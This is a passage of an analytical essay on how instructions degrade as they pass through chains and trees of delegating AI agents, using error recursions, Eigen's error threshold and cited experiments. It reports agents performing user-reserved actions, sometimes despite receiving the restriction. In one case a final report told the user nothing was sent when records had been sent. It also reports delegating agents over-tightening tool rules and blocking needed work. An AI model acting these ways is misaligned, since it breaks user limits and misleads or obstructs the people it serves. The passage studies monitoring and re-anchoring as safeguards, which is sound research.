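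The estimation questions come close to this extreme. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models see one another's answers and revise their own over two more rounds, the spread within each group fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. Agreement after such a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

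Repeated runs can also hide an ambiguity in the brief. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions made most of them strongly favour one reading of ambiguous sentences. A check that changes something the runs have in common is more likely to expose the other reading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task that didn't make clear what should happen when one input was empty. Qwen3.6-Flash repeatedly translated the description into two formal languages. Translations into the same language mostly agreed, but translations into different languages tended to give opposite readings. The researchers noticed this single case while inspecting results by hand.

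A different model can serve as a checker, but if it is closely related to the model it checks, it may accept errors it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' answers without an answer key. It judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

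The names of two models' vendors are a poor guide to whether the models fail independently. Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models were by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten the other's. Pairs whose texts had the least structure in common showed about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the texts predicted almost nothing about shared failure on their own.

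Even a fully independent checker needs something to check against. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a group of models of any size still judges software against a specification it didn't write and can't question. In the contract review, a checker that sees only the eighth restatement can check whether the review agent followed it. If the ban on contacting suppliers disappeared at the second layer, the checker would need the board's original brief to notice.

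## Whether returning to the original request bounds the error

Re-anchoring gives a layer the original request as well as the latest restatement. If a checker can spot the missing ban by reading the board's original brief, so can any layer that receives that brief. A re-anchored layer can look up what this particular principal wants, which a layer in a self-correcting chain has to guess.

### Two ways of returning

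Suppose that each layer sets its level of caution by averaging two readings, with weight w on the inherited version and 1 − w on the original. If the layer reads the original correctly, that reading has no error, so only a share w of the inherited error gets through:

eₖ = w·eₖ₋₁ + b + σ·zₖ

This is the recursion with a = w, so the contraction formulas apply and the error stays bounded for any w below 1. With w = 0.5, the typical error in the contract review levels off at 7 points as the chain grows.

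A chain can also return to the original request at intervals. Each layer works from the latest restatement alone, except that after every m restatements the next layer writes its brief from the original. Errors then build up over at most m layers, so the random part is at most σ√m and the bias at most m·b. With m = 4, these limits are 10 and 8 points.

| Layers (n) | Typical error, no return | Typical error, w = 0.5 | Typical error, return after every 4 layers |
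|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| 20 | 45.8 | 7.0 | 12.8 |

In the last column, the result depends only on the number of restatements since the latest return, so the best place for a return is just before the final agent acts. The same is true for clauses. At 95% fidelity per layer, 81% of clauses survive four layers, and a return raises this to 95%. But a layer that writes from the original alone also discards whatever earlier layers added, such as a plan for dividing 400 contracts among several agents. Complete returns therefore suit the parts of a brief that no layer should change, such as the ban on contacting suppliers.

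Neither method removes a misreading that every layer shares. If each copy of a model takes "with due care" to mean 70 when the board meant 60, a layer that consults the original reads 70 again and finds nothing wrong. With w = 0.5 and a bias of 2 points, the average error then tends to 14 points instead of 4.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a related result for linear regression models trained on the output of earlier models. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation also trains on all the earlier data, including the original data, the error stays below a fixed limit.

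The relay version is a layer that reads the original and every earlier restatement, and gives them all equal weight. The k-th layer then averages k versions, so one more version moves the average only slightly. Its error consists of its own contribution, half of the first layer's, a third of the second's, and so on down to 1/k of the contribution of the layer just before it. Without bias,

average of eₖ² = σ²·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

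The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, so the typical error stays below 1.28σ, or 6.4 points in the example. A constant bias still accumulates without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, but slowly. It adds 5.4 points after eight layers and 7.2 after 20, compared with 16 and 40 in a chain where no layer returns to the original request.

### What a return requires

These calculations take for granted that the original can correct the restatement. For that, several conditions have to hold:

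- The layer can obtain the original. Most subagents in Claude Code, for example, never see it.
- The original settles the question. If the board announced the ban on contacting suppliers at a later meeting, the written brief won't contain it, and a layer that trusts the brief may even remove it.
- The layer reads the original independently of the restatement. A layer that has just read that legal approval is a formality may read the original clause in the same light.
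- The original takes priority when the two conflict. Otherwise the layer may assume that a manager had a good reason for the change and keep it, which puts w close to 1.

### Rereading a message and returning to the source

A layer without the original request can still do more reasoning about the message it received, but the data-processing inequality limits what this can achieve. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves a version of this inequality for decisions, showing that a network of agents cannot do better on average than one ideal decision maker who has all the information that entered the network.

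They also give a formula for what a chain loses. Let Y be the right answer, M₀ the original evidence and Mₖ the message after k stages. Score a forecast by its logarithmic loss, which is larger the less probability the forecast gave to the right answer. The total loss from n stages of communication is then

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; Mₙ₋₁ | Mₙ)

Each term measures how much information about the answer is lost from one message to the next. No term can be negative, so later stages cannot recover information lost earlier. But the formula describes ideal use of each message, and a model that has overlooked something in its brief can still improve by rereading it.

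The fall in accuracy from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages that Zeng quotes comes from the same work. In the version dated March 2026, a single GPT-4.1 mini agent scored 90.7% on 200 multiple-choice questions, and a five-agent relay scored 22.5%. Relays of two and three agents scored 41.2% and 43.5%, so most of the drop came with the first handoff. Each question had four options, so the five-agent relay did slightly worse than guessing. Another three-agent relay, in which the agents apparently passed on probabilities for the options, scored 75.2%. The paper has since been rewritten around different experiments and no longer includes the relay result. For these reasons, the fall Zeng quotes is a poor estimate of how much accuracy a layer usually loses.

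The rewritten version has a more useful comparison. Specialist agents each read one record about an available resource and sent a short report, and a planner used the reports to assign resources to tasks. The planner decided correctly in five of eight cases. A reviewer who saw only the plan and the reports also got five right. A reviewer who could request the full records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records per case on average.

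Eight cases is a small sample, but Ao and colleagues also calculated the best decision that the reports could support in each case. That decision had, on average, a 45% chance of being wrong. The reviewer without access to the records had already reached it in all eight cases, so more reasoning could not have helped.

A layer can also return to the source selectively. In 24 similar cases, coordinators asked for between 1.0 and 1.6 full records on average, depending on what the specialists had been told to report, and completed every case correctly. They knew what kind of information each report left out. A layer that receives a fluent brief that omits the ban on contacting suppliers has no such warning, so it may not know to check the original request.

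### Which layer should see the original

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much access to the original problem helps. They split mathematics problems among four stages, each a separate call to the same model. In one version, every stage after the first received only the previous stage's message. In the other, those stages also received the original problem. The stages and their instructions were the same in both versions.

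On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% when each stage had only the message and 55.5% when each stage also had the problem. This was the largest gain in the main comparison, but 17 of 20 models clearly improved on the same test. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% in a single call, so giving each stage the problem recovered about 63% of the accuracy lost by dividing the work into stages.

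The gain came from the content of the problem. On a second test, three models gained nothing when Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all of the problem's words with blanks. Showing half of the problem also recovered almost nothing, which supports the condition that the original must be complete enough to settle the question.

It also mattered which stage saw the problem. In one pipeline, the second stage passed on only a condensed list, while the other handoffs kept more. For Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem to every stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the stage after the condensed list raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while showing it only to the stage before the list lowered accuracy by 2.5. The later position was better for all seven models on both tests. This agrees with the formal model of returns at intervals, in which a return to the original request repairs only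 the damage done before it.

Re-anchoring helps less when the restatement is better. In a three-stage pipeline, the first stage had to list the problem's quantities and its question. Telling that stage to include "every relationship stated between them" reduced Gemma 3 12B's re-anchoring gain from 36.5 points to 7.0. The models had at most 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, but the three newest still gained between 10 and 37 points in the four-stage test. The stages also had to transform the problem, so these gains probably overstate the benefit for a relay that only passes a brief along.

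In a companion experiment, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 120 arithmetic word problems, again divided into four stages. A program added a false step and a wrong answer to the first stage's message. The researchers showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages.

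| Model | No fault, message only | Fault, message only | Fault, problem shown to three stages | No fault, problem shown to three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 80.8% |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% |

(Accuracy with the fault is calculated from the published ratios.)

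Access to the problem helped every model, and most of the benefit came from the first stage that had it. With the fault in place, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 53.3% when one stage saw the problem, and to 60.0% with two or three. But even with access, three of the models did much worse than they did without the fault.

To find out why, Bu and colleagues replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line, while the later stages could still see the problem. Accuracy rose by 20.8 points for Phi-4 and 12.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The false message had apparently influenced these models even though they could have worked out the answer without it, so in effect w was above zero. The two Qwen models showed no clear difference, which suggests that they mainly lacked a good message from the first stage. The prompts may have weakened the original's authority, because they still told each stage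 that it did not have the problem even when it did.

The researchers also added an inspector to review the work. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that could not see the problem changed no results.

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a stage that sees the problem can ignore the earlier stages' work and start again. Bu and colleagues describe the successful repair as effectively a single call, and none of their pipelines reliably outperformed a single call. In the contract review, the board's brief would let a layer recover the ban on contacting suppliers, but not earlier agents' findings about the contracts.

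### More levels, and more reserved actions

The 600 office tasks in *MASDRIFT*, each with some actions reserved for the user's approval, are closer to real delegation. Agents carried out reserved actions much more often in deeper hierarchies:

| | One level of supervisors | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the hierarchy | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Tasks completed | 93.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
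| Tasks with a reserved action | 2.7% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| Tasks where the restriction weakened or disappeared | 14.7% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| Tool calls per task | 15 | 33 | 69 |

(Averages over five models, partly calculated from the results for each model.)

Adding levels did not make the restriction disappear more often, whereas it would have if every layer dropped the restriction with the same probability. At each depth, more than 70% of the losses occurred at the first handoff. This concentration may largely reflect one model, since teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for three-quarters of all losses in the study. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, only 53% of losses occurred at the first handoff.

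Xu and colleagues conclude that extra levels add agents that can act after a restriction has already been lost, rather than causing more losses. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 24.5% of tasks at three levels, but the restriction was judged lost in only 3.6%. So in at least a fifth of tasks, an agent took a reserved action although the restriction had apparently reached it. The judging model missed about a sixth of losses in a validation test, which is far too few to explain the gap. Most of these violations therefore look like failures to obey a limit, not interpretive errors.

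Xu and colleagues do not attribute the rise to depth alone, because handoffs and tool calls also increased with depth. Reserved actions made up about 0.5% of tool calls at one level and 1.1% at both two and three levels, so the increase from two levels to three is roughly what the extra tool calls alone would produce.

Some violations did follow directly from a lost restriction. In one task, a school had requested a child's immunisation record, and a nurse had to review the packet before anyone sent it. GPT-5.6 Sol, at the top of a two-level hierarchy, correctly passed this condition to both team supervisors. One supervisor then sent its two workers empty messages, and each worker sent the record to the school. A worker in the other team received the restriction and stopped at the draft. The user received a final report that nothing had been sent. If the two workers had seen the user's request,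 they would have known to wait.

### Checking against the request, or passing a policy down

Xu and colleagues tested two ways of preserving the user's limits. In both, a separate agent reads the original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. Each rule sets out what the tool may be used for and whether the team may use it now, only after approval, or never. A monitor checks every tool call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

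In the re-anchored version, the rules stay outside the hierarchy, and every call is checked against the original set. In the other version, each handoff carries a copy of the rules, which the delegating agents may tighten but not loosen. The results below cover hierarchies and peer networks together.

| Model | Reserved actions, no check | Reserved actions, original rules | Reserved actions, rules passed down | Change in completion, original rules | Change in completion, rules passed down |
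|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% | +0.7 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | +1.1 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% | −4.1 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −1.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | −4.5 | −36.3 |

(Reserved actions are shares of tasks, and changes in completion are in percentage points.)

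Passing the rules down nearly eliminated reserved actions, but partly by blocking up to 54.5% of the calls that agents needed for their tasks. The original rules blocked at most 3.5% and added less to the cost of running the agents. According to Xu and colleagues, delegating agents could not foresee what the agents below them would need, so they tightened the rules far beyond what the user had asked.

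The ban on loosening makes this worse because it prevents errors from cancelling, which turns random error into a bias. Suppose that each layer's noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 5 points, and the system discards every move that would lower the level of caution. Each layer would then add 2 points of caution on average (0.4 × σ), and eight layers would add 16. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar restriction on authority as a remedy for lost intent, and these results show how much useful work it can prevent.

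The reserved actions that remain under the original rules depend mostly on whether the user approves them. The experiment had no live user, so the system approved every request for confirmation. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs and refused every request, reserved actions fell to 0.1% of tasks or fewer. Completion fell by a further 5.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 1 point or less for the others. The replay could not show how agents would have changed their plans after a refusal.

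The original rules meet the conditions for re-anchoring unusually well because the agent that writes them never sees the team's messages and the monitor can overrule the team. The monitor also stops an agent that understands a limit and ignores it, so the fall in reserved actions does not measure how much interpretive error re-anchoring removes. If the agent that writes the rules misreads the request, the monitor will enforce the misreading on every call. This was rare in *MASDRIFT*, where users stated their limits explicitly, but a board that asks only for a review "with due care" gives the rule-writer much less to go on.

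## How detailed an instruction can be and still survive copying

The average share of clauses that survive is a poor guide when a board needs all of them to survive. A reviewer who follows 19 clauses of a contract review instruction but ignores the ban on contacting suppliers may do more harm than if there were no review.

If a brief has L clauses and each independently survives a restatement with probability p, the whole brief survives one restatement with probability p^L. After n restatements,

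chance that every clause survives = p^(L·n)

If each layer independently keeps each clause with probability 0.95, the chance that all 20 of the board's clauses survive eight layers is 0.95^160, or about 0.03%, although two-thirds of the clauses survive on average. Even the first layer passes on the complete brief only 36% of the time.

| Fidelity per clause (p) | 5 clauses | 20 clauses | 100 clauses | Longest brief with at least an even chance |
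|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 0.03% | practically 0 | 1 clause |
| 0.99 | 67% | 20% | 0.03% | 8 clauses |
| 0.999 | 96% | 85% | 45% | 86 clauses |

(Chance that the whole brief survives eight layers.)

Length and depth affect a brief's chance of arriving intact only through their product, the number of clauses times the number of layers. A brief with twice as many clauses therefore has the same chance of arriving intact after half as many layers.

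These figures depend heavily on assuming that losses are independent. If each layer had a 5% chance of losing the entire brief and otherwise lost nothing, the average clause would be just as likely to survive, but 66% of briefs would arrive whole. If every layer dropped the same clause each time, no brief would arrive whole. Average fidelity is therefore a poor guide to how many briefs arrive complete. In Zeng's experiment, the small model kept 81.7% of the facts after six hops of exact prose. With independent losses, only about 9% of its twelve-fact briefs would have been complete.

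### Eigen's limit on the length of a message

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, studied a similar problem in molecules that copy themselves. In a simplified version of the model, each molecule is a sequence of L symbols, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u (the equivalent of 1 − p for clauses). One sequence, called the master sequence, reproduces s times as fast as any other. The total population stays constant, and all molecules decay at the same rate.

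An exact copy needs all L symbols to be right, which has probability

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

For every copy that a competitor makes, the master sequence makes s copies, of which sQ are exact on average. It can hold its place only if sQ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives ln(s) − uL > 0, or

L < ln(s)/u

This limit is called the error threshold. At an error rate of 1%, the longest sequence that selection can preserve has about 230 symbols if s = 10 and about 69 if s = 2. Better copying raises the limit much more than stronger selection does, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of s. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the limit for s = 10 to 2,300 symbols. To reach that limit at an error rate of 1%, the master sequence would have to reproduce ten billion times as fast as its competitors.

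Below the limit, the master sequence settles at a share of (sQ − 1)/(s − 1) of the population, which can be small well before the sequence disappears. With s = 10 and u = 1%, the share is 30% for a sequence of 100 symbols and 4% for one of 200.

When a population crosses the threshold, other sequences replace the master sequence and keep reproducing, so *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this from extinction. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (2011), a finite population in Eigen's classical model then drifts through the space of possible sequences. A relay that loses the board's brief would likewise keep producing briefs, which might read just as well as the original. When Bull and colleagues reviewed the threshold, it was still a theoretical result that no experiment had demonstrated.

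### Selection among restatements

In a delegation chain, selection would mean writing several restatements and keeping those closest to the original. In an ordinary chain, each layer writes one restatement and passes it on however far it has drifted, so s = 1. Since ln(1) = 0, the limit on length is zero. Briefs of every length decay steadily, with no threshold, and longer ones decay faster.

Suppose instead that each layer of the contract review writes several drafts, and a checker compares them with the board's original and passes on the most complete one. The whole brief then survives eight layers 9% of the time with three drafts per layer, and 91% with ten. These figures assume that the drafts fail independently, which may not be true of drafts from a single model.

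Writing ten drafts only slows the decay, because eventually all ten will be defective. Biologists call the equivalent chance loss in small populations Muller's ratchet. A true threshold requires many versions to survive side by side. If each layer wrote m drafts of every version it received, the number of intact versions would multiply by mQ per layer on average. With Q = 0.36, as in the example, that number would grow with three drafts per version (3 × 0.36 = 1.08) and shrink with two. But if nobody discarded the defective versions, three drafts per version would produce 6,561 briefs at the eighth layer.

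A checker that can compare drafts with the original could usually pass on the original instead. Selection is therefore most useful when layers must rewrite the brief, for example in another language. A checker without the original can only choose the draft that seems best to it, so selection preserves whatever the checker prefers.

Weak selection may also favour vague briefs. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* (Wilke, 2005) describes "survival of the flattest", in which a slowly reproducing type displaces a faster one because errors harm it less. The type that produces more offspring free of harmful errors wins. A vague brief with five clauses survives a restatement intact 77% of the time, compared with 36% for the board's 20-clause brief. The vague brief would therefore displace the detailed one unless selection favoured the detailed one by more than 2.2 to 1.

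Copying errors can also benefit Eigen's molecules, because some variants reproduce faster than the master sequence. Errors don't benefit a delegation chain in this way as long as correctness means matching the principal's intent.

### Which objections carry over from biology

Wilke points out that the threshold depends on the fitness landscape, which sets how fast each possible sequence reproduces. Most studies have used a landscape with a single peak, where one error lowers the growth rate as much as fifty do. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives a counterexample in which every further error lowers the growth rate by the same amount and there is no sharp transition.

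This objection applies to instructions. A checker that accepts only complete drafts creates a single peak, while one that counts the surviving clauses creates a gradual slope. With the second kind, the brief would lose detail little by little as error rates rose.

Many briefs can also lose a clause or two and still be useful. *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva, 2024) extends Eigen's formula to copying that allows a set number of errors. As a rough illustration, counting copies with one error as successes would raise the limit from 230 symbols to about 390 when s = 10 and u = 1%. In a relay, however, tolerated losses add up. If each of eight layers may drop one clause, the final brief may be missing eight clauses.

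Researchers also dispute whether the threshold exists when some mutations are lethal. Wilke argued that it cannot, because dead mutants do not compete with the master sequence. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof behind this claim covers only a line of genotypes in which each can mutate only into its neighbours. In the full space of sequences, they found that a high share of lethal mutants can create a threshold where there would otherwise be none. By their criterion, the threshold can disappear only if very few mutants are viable. For a 100-symbol sequence that reproduces twice as fast as its nearest mutants, that means fewer than 2% of possible sequences.

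The equivalent of a lethal mutation is a restatement so garbled that the next agent rejects it. In relay experiments, later agents acted on the damaged briefs because most were still usable, so this dispute probably matters little for delegation.

Back mutation matters more. Eigen's simple formula neglects these errors, which turn a mutant back into the master sequence. Bull and colleagues show that if they can occur, the master never vanishes completely and there is no strict threshold. When they are rare, the practical difference is negligible.

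A layer that restores a missing clause has the same effect, and can do so far more often than a random mutation would. If layers in the contract review repaired 20% of missing clauses, 1.9% of chains would deliver the whole brief after eight layers, compared with 0.03% without repair. With repair, that share would eventually settle at 1.2% instead of falling to zero. A layer can restore only the clauses it can infer.

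### The threshold in studies of culture

Researchers have applied similar models to skills and customs that people learn from one another. *Fidelity and the emergence of stable and cumulative sociotechnical systems* (2013) uses a model like Eigen's and finds that fidelity sets the "bandwidth" of cultural transmission, or how much can pass between generations under selection. High fidelity alone did not keep complex traditions stable, so other factors must also support them. Andersson and Törnberg (2016), in *Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill*, consider how fidelity, population size and selection together affect cultural complexity.

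*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) reports a different kind of threshold, the fidelity above which a species comes to rely on learning from others. In its simulations, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions when fidelity exceeded 85%, provided that social learning was already widespread. When most individuals started out learning on their own, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. Neither figure is a limit on message length, so neither shows that a relay with 85% fidelity is safe.

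Traditions also undergo selection, because people can see which tools work and copy the makers whose tools work best. A brief that passes down a chain once gets no such test before the last agent acts. Testing for a limit on length in language-model relays would require varying the number of clauses, but every brief in Zeng's experiment contained twelve facts.

### How much detail to include

A shorter brief is more likely to arrive whole, but any clause the board leaves out is sure to be missing. If each clause's chance of being copied correctly does not depend on the brief's length, the board therefore gains nothing by cutting a necessary clause. Shortening helps if each extra clause makes the others harder to preserve.

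Suppose that the loss rate per clause is proportional to the number of clauses, u = c·L. The expected number that survive n layers is

L·(1 − c·L)ⁿ

which is greatest at L = 1/(c·(n + 1)). If c is 0.25%, a brief of 20 clauses has the familiar loss rate of 5%, and the best length for eight layers is about 44 clauses.

| Clauses in the brief | Loss rate per layer | Clauses expected after 8 layers |
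|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 13.3 |
| 44 | 11% | 17.3 |
| 80 | 20% | 13.4 |

If the board wrote 80 clauses, barely more would survive than if it wrote 20, and it could not predict which clauses those would be. The best length also falls with depth, from 200 clauses for one restatement to 44 for eight. Laban and colleagues found that models damaged longer documents more, which suggests that fidelity falls with length. However, their tasks involved editing, and the straight-line relation used here is only an assumption.

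### Repetition, purpose and exact copying

Instead of cutting clauses, the board could state each one twice. If the two copies survive independently, at least one copy of a given clause reaches the end of the eight-layer chain 89% of the time, and the whole brief arrives in 9% of chains. Repetition helps much more if each layer uses one copy to restore the other. A clause then disappears only when a single layer loses both copies, which has a 0.25% chance of happening at each layer, and the whole brief arrives in 67% of chains.

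However, a model that summarises is likely to delete the repetition, and a layer that misreads a clause may misread both copies. Numbering the clauses takes less space and shows when one is missing, unless an earlier layer has renumbered the list, but it cannot restore the missing clause. *The evolution of an ancient technology* (2017), a study of traditional weaving, found that weavers' practices mostly served to reduce errors and discourage innovation. It suggests that all complex, long-lived cultural traditions will turn out to have ways of detecting and correcting errors.

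The board can also explain what a clause is for. Suppose the brief says that the company may sue some suppliers and does not want to warn them. An agent that reads this can infer the ban on contacting suppliers. If the explanation survives as often as any other clause, and the agent infers the ban from it 90% of the time, the ban takes effect in 86% of chains instead of 66%.

*Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (2021) describes a related debate in research on culture, over whether traditions stay stable because learners imitate faithfully or whether learners rebuild much of a behaviour for themselves. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022) includes the discovery of fundamental principles among the ways cultures have improved fidelity, along with simpler steps and teaching. A layer cannot work out arbitrary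 details, such as a date or a list of suppliers, from an instruction's purpose, and if it misreads the purpose it may get several clauses wrong at once.

Exact copying helps most with arbitrary details. In Zeng's test of exact prose, the strong model lost none of 1,200 facts, and messages averaged 143 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 194 for JSON. If the facts were independent, finding no losses would still be compatible with a true loss rate of about 0.04% per hop. Even at that rate, a brief of about 200 clauses would have an even chance of passing through eight layers intact, as long as fidelity did not fall with length.

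For chains that include weak models, Zeng suggests having a strong model put the brief into a fixed structure once and then having the weak models only pass it on. The experiments did not test this combination.

The instruction to copy exactly must itself survive, unlike the record-keeping instructions in Li and colleagues' simulated semester. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes the same problem in early life, called Eigen's paradox: a molecule too short to encode error-correcting enzymes could not grow longer without them. Zeng avoided the problem by giving the copying instruction to each agent directly. A developer can also have an ordinary program attach the fixed clauses to each message, so no model has to copy them.

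## How errors combine when tasks branch into subtasks

The board's review covers 400 contracts, so one agent at the end of a chain would probably not do all of it. Each layer would divide its work among several agents and combine their results. The chain then becomes a tree, and the harm from a misreading depends on how the layers combine the results.

### Four rules of combination

Suppose k agents each produce a correct result with probability q, and their errors are independent. The last column below is for three agents, each with q = 95% or, for numerical results, a typical error of 5 points.

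| Rule | Formula | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every result must be right | chance of success = qᵏ | 86% |
| Results are averaged | typical error = σ/√k | 2.9 points |
| A majority decides (k odd) | chance of success = sum of C(k, j)·qʲ·(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ for all j above k/2 | 99.3% |
| The best result is kept | chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ | 99.99% |

(C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of k.)

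A majority vote helps only if each agent is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Keeping the best result requires someone who can recognise it, since a random choice would be right no more often than a single agent.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of wages and growth on the rule that every part must be right. The O-rings were components of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded when they malfunctioned, although it had thousands of other parts. In the model, a product needs N tasks, and qᵢ is the share of its value that it can be expected to keep after worker i's task. With capital fixed, expected output is proportional to

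N·q₁·q₂·…·q_N

A q of 0.95 can mean that a worker ruins one product in 20 or lowers the value of every product by 5%. Either way, two mediocre workers cannot replace a good one. Firms also do best when they put good workers together. If a developer has two agents with q = 0.99 and two with q = 0.80, pairing agents with equal q on two-part tasks gives an average of 1.62 successes for every two tasks, while mixed pairs give 1.58.

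Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a 1983 paper of the same name, considers how individual contributions make up a public good. In the weakest-link case, the result equals the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. In the best-shot case, it equals the largest. Hirshleifer also gives a formula for cases between the weakest link and a simple sum:

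X = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₖ·xₖ

Here the contributions x run from smallest to largest, and the weights w set how much each one matters. The formula can express all four rules if a right result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. All the weight goes on the smallest result if every part must be right, on the middle one if a majority decides, and on the largest if only the best counts. Equal weights give the average.

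Kremer's product and Hirshleifer's minimum agree when each part is either entirely right or entirely wrong, but not when parts are slightly flawed. If a task has eight parts that each keep 95% of their value, the whole task keeps 95% of its value under the minimum and 66% under the product. The product therefore suits tasks where flaws accumulate, and the minimum suits tasks where only the worst flaw matters.

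### A tree with eight reviewers

Suppose that the board divides the contracts between two managers, each manager divides them between two team leaders, and each team leader divides them between two reviewers. Eight reviewers then have 50 contracts each. To reach them all, the ban on contacting suppliers has to survive 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 handoffs. One call to a supplier could give the review away, so every handoff matters. If each one independently preserves the ban with a probability of 95%, the chance that all eight reviewers receive it is

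0.95¹⁴ = 49%

The paths to the eight reviewers overlap, because four reviewers depend on the same handoff from the board to their manager. Each path has three handoffs, so the ban reaches any one reviewer with a probability of 0.95³, or 86%. If the eight paths were independent, they would all succeed 29% of the time (0.857⁸). But that calculation counts the risk at the shared handoff four times, and counts 24 handoffs in total instead of 14.

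Under other rules, assuming independent paths makes the tree look safer than it is:

| Rule | Actual tree | If the eight paths were independent | Top two handoffs made perfect | Bottom eight handoffs made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight reviewers get the ban | 49% | 29% | 54% | 74% |
| Average share of reviewers who get it | 86% | 86% | 90% | 90% |
| At least five get it | 88% | 98% | 98% | 89% |
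| At least one gets it | 99.7% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

Shared handoffs make reviewers succeed or fail together. This raises both the chance that all eight are right and the chance that backups fail at the same time. The ban reaches nobody in 0.28% of cases, about 16,000 times as often as it would with independent paths.

The last two columns show that the best place to check also depends on the rule. If one uninformed reviewer can spoil the review, the developer should check the eight bottom handoffs, because most of the opportunities for error are there. If all eight reviewers judge the same contracts and a majority decides, checking the two top handoffs takes less work and is more effective. An error at either one misleads four reviewers, which is enough to prevent a majority.

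The chance of success also depends on the tree's shape. If the board briefed all eight reviewers directly, there would be only eight handoffs, and the chance that all eight succeeded would be 66%. If the board and each intermediary instead sent the same brief down both branches, only seven briefs would have to be right, and the chance of success would be 70%. Reporting back up adds further risk. If each of the 14 upward handoffs also preserved an essential finding 95% of the time, the whole exchange would succeed only 24% of the time.

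Many systems also have one coordinator at the top, as the 15-agent hierarchies of Xu and colleagues did. This adds one handoff that every path shares. The chance that at least one reviewer gets the ban then falls from 99.7% to 94.7%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise it above 95%.

### What averaging cannot remove

The same limit applies to instructions of degree. Suppose that several copies of the chain each arrive at a level of caution, and the board uses the average. If the copies share m handoffs before they split, and each of k copies then has j handoffs of its own,

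typical error of the average = σ·√(m + j/k)

This assumes no bias and a carry-over factor of 1. Averaging divides the squared error from the separate handoffs by k, but leaves the squared error from the shared ones unchanged. With eight copies, three handoffs on each path and σ = 5, the results are:

| Where the copies split | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| Before the first handoff | 3.1 points |
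| After the first handoff | 5.6 points |
| After the second handoff | 7.3 points |
| Nowhere (a single chain) | 8.7 points |

The board's tree splits at every level, so its average lies in between, with a typical error of 4.7 points.

Copies that split at the start can still err together if they run the same model. If σ now stands for the typical error of a whole copy, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of ρ,

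typical error of the average = σ·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

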